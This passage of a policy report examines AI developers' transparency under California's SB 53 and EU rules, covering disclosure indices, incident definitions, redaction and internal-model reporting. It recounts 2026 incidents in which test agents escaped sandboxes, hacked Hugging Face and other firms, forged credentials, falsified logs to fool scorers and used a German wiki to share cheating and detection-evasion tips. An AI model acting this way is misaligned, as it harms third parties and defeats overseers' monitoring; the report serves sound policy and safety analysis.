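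OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

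The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following its framework, rather than of publishing too little. It could make that case because OpenAI had published a fairly specific commitment and then disclosed the model's rating. A vaguer framework would have given critics less basis for an accusation. Disclosure also helped OpenAI's defence, because the company had explained its reading of the framework in the model's system card. Even so, the dispute gives other developers another reason to keep their commitments vague.

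### How much companies publish overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which dates from just before SB 53 took effect, is the most thorough measure of what AI companies choose to publish. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including disclosures about training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

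The drop from 58 exaggerates how much companies have cut back on disclosure, because the mix of companies changed and only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For instance, a company no longer earns a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation".

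But some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta described the kinds of request Llama 2 should refuse but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, while the other two, IBM and the business AI company Writer, improved sharply.

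Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, scored in the middle: Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

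The five companies differed much more on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each met 60 per cent of the indicators on risks and 80 per cent of those on mitigations. Google met 20 and 40 per cent respectively, and Meta met 20 per cent and none. Of all 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could invite lawsuits.

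None of these scores measures the effect of SB 53. A company could comply fully with the law and still score badly on the index, because the law doesn't require disclosures about training data, energy use or the number of users. There seems to be no 2026 edition of the index yet, since Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026.

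For the index's first edition, in 2023, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, and the companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Some of it was harmless, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data. Part of the earlier silence was therefore probably not strategic, and may have lasted only because nobody at those companies had the job of answering.

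However, a company can ignore a request. Stanford CRFM reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 per cent in 2025. Those that submitted reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Some of that gap reflects which companies were willing to take part. Participants also did better on six indicators that the researchers could check without a company's help, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5.

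*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored gaps in the public documentation of 50 models, giving the most weight to safety. Out of a possible 200 points on each subject, the models lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucination (when a model makes things up) and 116 on child safety, the three biggest losses. SB 53 will do little about hallucination or child safety, which its definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out.

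Three language models scored the documentation for the Atlas, with a majority vote deciding whether it covered each subject in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The scoring cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it often, but the results depend on what the models classify as detailed. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders with about 80 per cent, although it came joint last in the Stanford index. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of subjects, because xAI publishes a fair amount about refusals and dangerous capabilities but very little about data, computing power or users. Companies can therefore cite whichever ranking makes them look more transparent.

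### Open-ended summaries and tick-boxes

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, in different ways. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the first disclosures as short and vague. It quotes OpenAI's statement that "We also develop our systems using synthetic data" and notes that Google covered all its generative AI services in one brief statement. xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

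The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, but developers fill in a standard form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. That answer is coarse, but xAI had earned no points for data size in the Stanford index, so it disclosed in a required box with fixed options what it had not volunteered. SB 53's four summaries are closer to California's approach to training data, since each developer decides how much detail to give.

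### Why some developers publish more

One likely reason some companies disclose more than others is the type of customer they serve. The four companies in the Stanford index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues reason that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know more about it. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was wrong for a business-focused firm. The type of customer also can't explain why Anthropic publishes so much more about safety than xAI, since both sell to businesses and consumers.

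Reputation and expected regulation are hard to separate as motives for disclosure. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, but by the end of the year, before SB 53's reporting duty began, it had published documentation for Grok 4.1, which Mamirov and colleagues reviewed. The company may have been responding to criticism or preparing for SB 53, which Newsom had already signed.

Regulation seems to have influenced which risks developers discuss. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, which is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Google added it to its framework, and xAI, which has signed part of the Code, reported testing for it in the Grok 4.20 card. Some disclosure that looks voluntary in California may therefore be preparation for European rules. Signatories of the Code scored 11 points higher on the index than other companies, but the Code appeared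 too late in the scoring process to have caused much of that difference.

Companies that already publish probably find it easier to continue because they have the staff and templates in place, but some have cut back anyway. Among the six companies the index has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025.

The influence of staff is the hardest to measure. Researchers who run safety tests often want to publish the results, and they may leave a company that hides their work. SB 53 gives safety staff some additional power by requiring large developers to let them report violations and serious dangers anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation. But these provisions don't help a researcher who thinks a lawful system card discloses too little, unless the omission conceals a violation or a serious danger.

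Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this but doesn't explain where the priorities come from. If they come mostly from a company's leaders, new leaders could change them.

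## Incident reports and the events that fall outside the definition

A developer decides what goes into its system card, but it has less control over who hears about an accident, because someone outside the company may suffer the damage and publish an account first. In 2026, AI models being tested at several companies broke into other organisations' computers. California officials said the best-known break-in did not meet the threshold for an incident report. The public learned of these events partly from statements that no American law required and partly from victims, reporters and outside researchers.

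### What counts as a critical safety incident

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, according to Arnold and Llerena, who write for the Institute for Law & AI. The statutory text, as given in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
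- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply to an event that harms nobody. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone died or was injured as a result.

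The state's incident report form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could fit all this into a paragraph without naming the model or saying how long the problem went unnoticed. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a paragraph would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the developer should have taken earlier incidents as a warning, and how quickly it alerted the victims.

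### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

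The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The statement by Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, comes from Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
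| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal system; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
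| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |
| 28 July | Modal's technology chief says that an OpenAI agent also hacked one of its customers; OpenAI reports that its models accessed four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the activity behind the breach began in May |
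| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside research groups publish a 91-page one |

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published on 16 July (Willison, 2026). It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

### Whether the law required a report

The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so OpenAI had to report it only if the deception category applied. Arnold and Llerena went through that category's elements in July, when few facts were public, and concluded that the law "arguably" did not require a report. Evidence that came out later makes some of the elements easier to judge.

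On deception, they wrote that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found that the agents had. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of that work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to fool an automatic scorer. They "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A regulator could argue that deceiving a company's scoring program is deceiving the company. OpenAI could answer that a scorer marks a test and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The regulator would have better evidence in OpenAI's own account, which says that agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems.

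The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation is arguably met, and the wording supports them. Press accounts have tended to treat the incident as exempt because it occurred during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which reads the exclusion too broadly. It also states that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the deception category.

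They consider the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the harm it could do, and breaking into a company's servers for help with a test falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the statute requires evidence of increased risk, not actual harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk also names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this event involved both. A state lawyer would also quote OpenAI (2026), which called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its role, and in August used the words "warning shot".

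The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. Its representative Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings on deception. If the 15-day limit ran from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, any report was due by 4 August, also before those findings came out. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the law in general. A developer has to establish contested facts about deception and risk before it must report, although reports are meant to bring out such facts.

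### Why OpenAI disclosed anyway

OpenAI's post of 21 July was public and went well beyond the four items on the state's form. OpenAI named one of the models, said that another was unreleased and more capable, and admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and judge what models can now do.

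That reason is plausible, but the company also had little to gain from silence by then. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack, and the FBI knew about it. Suppose a company loses 6 units of reputation if it comes forward and 10 if someone else exposes it. It then loses less, on average, by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 60 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent while the victim suspects nothing, a silent company loses an average of 2 units. If the chance rises to 80 per cent once the victim has called in investigators, the average loss is 8, and the company does better to come forward. Unlike unraveling, this does not require readers to become more sceptical.

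Some of what OpenAI disclosed is harder to explain by fear of exposure. KQED reports that the day before OpenAI admitted the breach, the company described another unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's August account also revealed that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, which made the company look worse.

Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its earlier post. Forlini found that OpenAI's August report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help readers judge how far the company had pushed the models towards the reported behaviour.

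### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the clearest case of a company disclosing incidents that outsiders had not noticed. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the break-ins.

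This looks much like unraveling. Once OpenAI had disclosed its incident, customers had reason to wonder about every other developer, and a company with a less serious incident could gain by disclosing it. Anthropic's post lists the differences from OpenAI's case. For example, Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake rather than by breaking out, and the newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic also published facts that hurt it, including that an older model kept attacking after identifying a system as real and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data.

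Fear of exposure may have contributed to disclosure here too, since Anthropic had to tell the victims, and any of them could have gone to the press. But Anthropic had searched for the incidents itself. Until 23 July it could truthfully have said it knew of none, and the easiest way to remain able to say so was not to search.

The order of events at Meta is less clear. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune wrote that the technology publication The Information reported the hack first, on 6 August, and that Meta then confirmed it. The Information's article, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), relied on people familiar with the matter. Meta's statement did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, told NPR listeners that it was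 "very brief and vague".

KQED warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and others did not mean they had nothing to report. According to Willison, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Irregular, the testing contractor involved, had also been involved at Anthropic and Meta. A reader who inferred from Google's silence in July that an incident had occurred would have been right, though Google may not have known of it yet.

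### The German wiki

The next disclosure came from outsiders, when Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, on 4 September. The article reported that, beginning in May, agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, turning it into a message board for tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Independent researchers working with the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale had found the edits in late August while searching the web for such activity. About half the accounts that made the edits had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

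Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

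The company confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", as Satter reported. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. The comparison has some merit, because OpenAI said in its August account that agents had sometimes left notes for each other in external systems during training. But that account does not mention a wiki, or thousands of posts on someone else's website.

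On 28 July OpenAI had also written that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. That statement may have been a half-truth, accurate but misleading because of what it left out, if the company already knew about the wiki, but it was accurate at the time if the company learned of the wiki in August. OpenAI has not said when it found out. After the July breach, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer.

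| Event | How it became public | Had anyone outside the company noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | The victim announced it; OpenAI admitted its role five days later | Yes |
| Three break-ins by Claude | Anthropic announced them | Apparently not |
| Break-in by Meta's model | A press report and a short company statement, within about a day of each other | Yes, the press had sources |
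| German wiki | Reuters and independent researchers; OpenAI confirmed it a day later | Yes |

Exposure by third parties explains more of this record than unraveling does. OpenAI admitted to the breach that a victim was investigating, but stayed silent about the wiki until reporters had the story. Its admission of the breach then prompted one round of disclosure, at Anthropic, that resembles unraveling. The process could not easily go further because outsiders did not know which other developers had searched their own records. In Dye's model, this kind of doubt stops unraveling. The record also omits any incident that nobody has yet exposed or admitted. According to Fortune, the researchers had found more affected websites within days of the Reuters story.

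### What investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the models' unedited reasoning, which Greenblatt calls "an excellent precedent". But the agreement restricted them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using message boards since May.

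Because of these limits, the investigators could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but could not say what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. Nolan quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who argued that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for access and have to weigh that when deciding how hard to push.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. It could continue even if the event falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, because the law also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must cover the risks of using models internally. Nobody outside government can say how well companies are meeting these duties. At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

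On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, and a company that only wanted to disclose as little as possible would be unlikely to do that. The proposed wording would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's and Meta's victims, but probably not the German wiki incident, because anyone could edit the wiki and it held no obvious secrets.

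### The European duty

The EU requires reports of a wider range of events. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents. According to Nolan, the deadline is generally 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It also says that serious incidents include serious harm to rights, property or the environment, as well as harm to health. The breach of Hugging Face seems to fit the cybersecurity category whether or not any model deceived its developer, but the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories.

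Even so, OpenAI did report the wiki. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, the European duty produced information that American law did not, and confidentiality may have made it easier to file. If it arrived afterwards, OpenAI told the regulator only what reporters had already published. Either way, the public learned nothing from the filing, because European incident reports go to authorities. Euronews (2026) reported that after the Reuters story, members of the European Parliament called on the Commission's AI Office to act urgently instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

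### The case for a narrow definition

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. A broad duty could easily overwhelm a small office. METR has found that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tasks. In more than 7 per cent of the records from the Hugging Face investigation, an agent deliberately produced false output, and the examples the investigators saw were tests that anyone would easily have noticed. If each such record had counted as an incident, a single week of testing would have produced roughly a hundred reports, nearly all of them useless to an emergency agency.

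Security is another reason for caution, because a detailed report may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. Writing one during an attack also takes engineers away from the response. Arnold and Llerena accept the point about timing and suggest a simple notice first, with details to follow. A broad reporting duty might also discourage companies from searching old test records, as Anthropic did, if every discovery led to a filing and perhaps an investigation.

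The argument that reporting takes too much work is weaker. Four short answers take little time to write, and a lawyer probably needs longer to decide whether an event meets every element of the deception category than to fill in the form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. A rule using that definition would cover many near misses, so it would need some test of seriousness to limit the number of reports.

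These arguments justify some limit on reports of deception, which is common and hard to define. They are a much weaker justification for requiring an injury before a theft of model weights must be reported. Such a theft should be rare and comparatively easy to recognise, and the state would want to know about it before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people.

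## Capability reports, internal models and redaction

State law requires an incident report only after something has gone wrong. A capability report describes what a model can do that might cause severe harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. Capability reports matter most for models that only a developer's own staff can use, because outsiders cannot test them. Such models can be more capable than any on sale. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its most capable model on 15 July was unreleased. It called this model Model 2 and considered it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

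The public version of that report also contained facts that reflected badly on the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. SB 53 does not list either among the facts a developer must publish.

### What developers must report about internal models

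Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. The law does not define a summary or list what one must cover, so a developer might send two sentences that name the models it assessed and describe the risk as low, and argue that it had complied.

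The word "any" extends the duty to assessments that the developer made outside its published framework. If a researcher's side experiment amounts to an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, the state should get a summary of it, though the public will not. But a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer's framework creates the pressure to make one, because it must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. How useful the summaries are to the state therefore depends heavily on commitments that the developer wrote itself.

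Few people will see the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. The annual public report that begins in 2027 covers only incidents, so California has no duty to tell the public even how many summaries it received.

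Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice write a model report for the European Commission's AI Office. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the measure that requires a company to explain what it has used the model for and what it expects to use it for, such as developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A company that lets a model write most of the training code for its successor, and never assesses whether this is dangerous, would have to describe the practice in a European model report but would have nothing to send to California. But a European model report accompanies a model that the company puts on the market, so a model that is never released may not need one, while California's duty applies to that model in full.

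Charnock and colleagues fault both regimes for not specifying which facts about internal models a developer has to disclose, or which of those facts it should make public.

### The redaction rule

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

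A developer might write that it had removed two laboratory steps from its account of a virology test because they would help someone make a weapon. Readers would then know that the information existed, which would remove the doubt that lets companies hide bad results in Dye's model.

The redaction rule covers only what a developer removes from a document, and a transparency report has to contain only summaries. A developer that leaves a result out of a summary from the start has redacted nothing, so it does not have to tell readers about the omission or keep a fuller version. It can therefore avoid explaining redactions by writing a shorter document. The rule also covers only published documents, so it does not require a developer to keep the full assessment behind a confidential summary to the state.

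The law gives nobody routine access to the retained text, so in a dispute the Attorney General would probably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. Developers also need not disclose how important the missing passage was. The statement "We removed technical details for security reasons" could refer to a footnote or to the main evidence for the report's conclusion.

### Results with safeguards on or off

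A model's score on a dangerous task depends on whether the testers left its safeguards in place. Evaluators call a test without safeguards pre-mitigation and a test with them post-mitigation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that either result can mislead on its own.

Suppose a model gives useful answers to 70 out of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus when its safeguards are off, and to two when they are on. A company that publishes only the score of two accurately reports what an ordinary customer can get, but leaves out what a thief who stole the model, or a user who bypassed the safeguards, could get. If the next model scores 90 with safeguards off and still two with them on, readers will see no change. Publishing only the score of 70 would make the product look far more dangerous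 than it is for most users.

FAR.AI's researchers examined the safety disclosures of leading developers and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions, that their methods varied, and that published results were often too vague to inform policy. SB 53 does little about this, because a developer may commit to only one kind of test in its own framework.

For models used inside a company, test results with safeguards off are often more relevant than results with them on. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a score with the normal safeguards would have been a poor guide to what those agents could do. FAR.AI's paper recommends requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public disclosure. That division makes sense because attackers could use a published score with safeguards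 off to see how much they would gain by defeating the safeguards.

### Conclusions without the evidence for them

A company can also publish its conclusion but describe the evidence too briefly for anyone to check it. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

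A reassuring survey can provide very little evidence if its sample is small. If a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all of them say no, as many as 14 per cent of all staff might still say yes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A summary that reported only that "none of the staff surveyed" said yes would be accurate, but readers would need the sample size to judge how weak the evidence was.

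Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which Anthropic only summarized. A report with nothing blacked out can therefore be harder to check than one with several visible gaps. By contrast, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages left out of the public version, so at least one outsider knew exactly what was missing.

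### What METR saw at Anthropic

In two rounds of work in autumn 2026, METR compared what Anthropic had published in August with what the company knew. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

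Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers still can't see the examples, but they now know that the public report made the monitoring look stronger than it was.

The second round was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and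 computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

METR estimated that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

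Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

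METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, so the public has to take METR's word that it found none strong enough to stop further acceleration. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. That uncertainty is a good reason to want other experts to see the evidence.

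METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a document must explain what kind of information it removed and why, but it does not have to say whether its conclusion depends on that information.

The private evidence also changed how Anthropic's August statement looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's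 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public wording was consistent with all of this. A reader as careful as Grossman's apple buyer would have correctly taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean "almost 2", but most readers are not that careful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

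Including recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are included.

In each of these comparisons, the hidden evidence was less reassuring than the public version, as someone drawing an adverse inference would expect. But companies don't always hide the evidence that matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report covered agents going rogue, and evidence of misbehaviour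 is probably less useful to a competitor than figures on how to train a better model.

### Figures on research automation

Developers also volunteer some facts about how they use models in their own research. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. They also note that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Readers can't tell from either disclosure how much of the company's research the agents do.

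A success rate would be more specific, but it could still mislead. Suppose a developer reports that its agents completed 50 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them in March and 68 per cent in October. In both months, the agents might have succeeded at 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of coding tasks. If staff gave them equal numbers of each in March, but four monitoring tasks for every coding task in October, the overall success rate would rise from 50 to 68 per cent without any improvement in the models. To interpret the rise, readers would need to know how the mix of tasks had changed.

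Headline figures can also measure different things. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that staff who used Claude Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive, but METR estimates the company's overall acceleration at about twofold. Both figures could be right, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run.

A high rate of automation also looks promising to investors but worrying to regulators. A developer might publish a high figure out of candour, to impress customers, or both. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a large number in August but chose cautious wording, perhaps because its own policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

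### A disclosure list for internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about models they use internally. The questions also cover models on sale if the company uses them for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems. A definition limited to unreleased models would exclude a public model that was rewriting the company's training code.

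| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research; the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to them |
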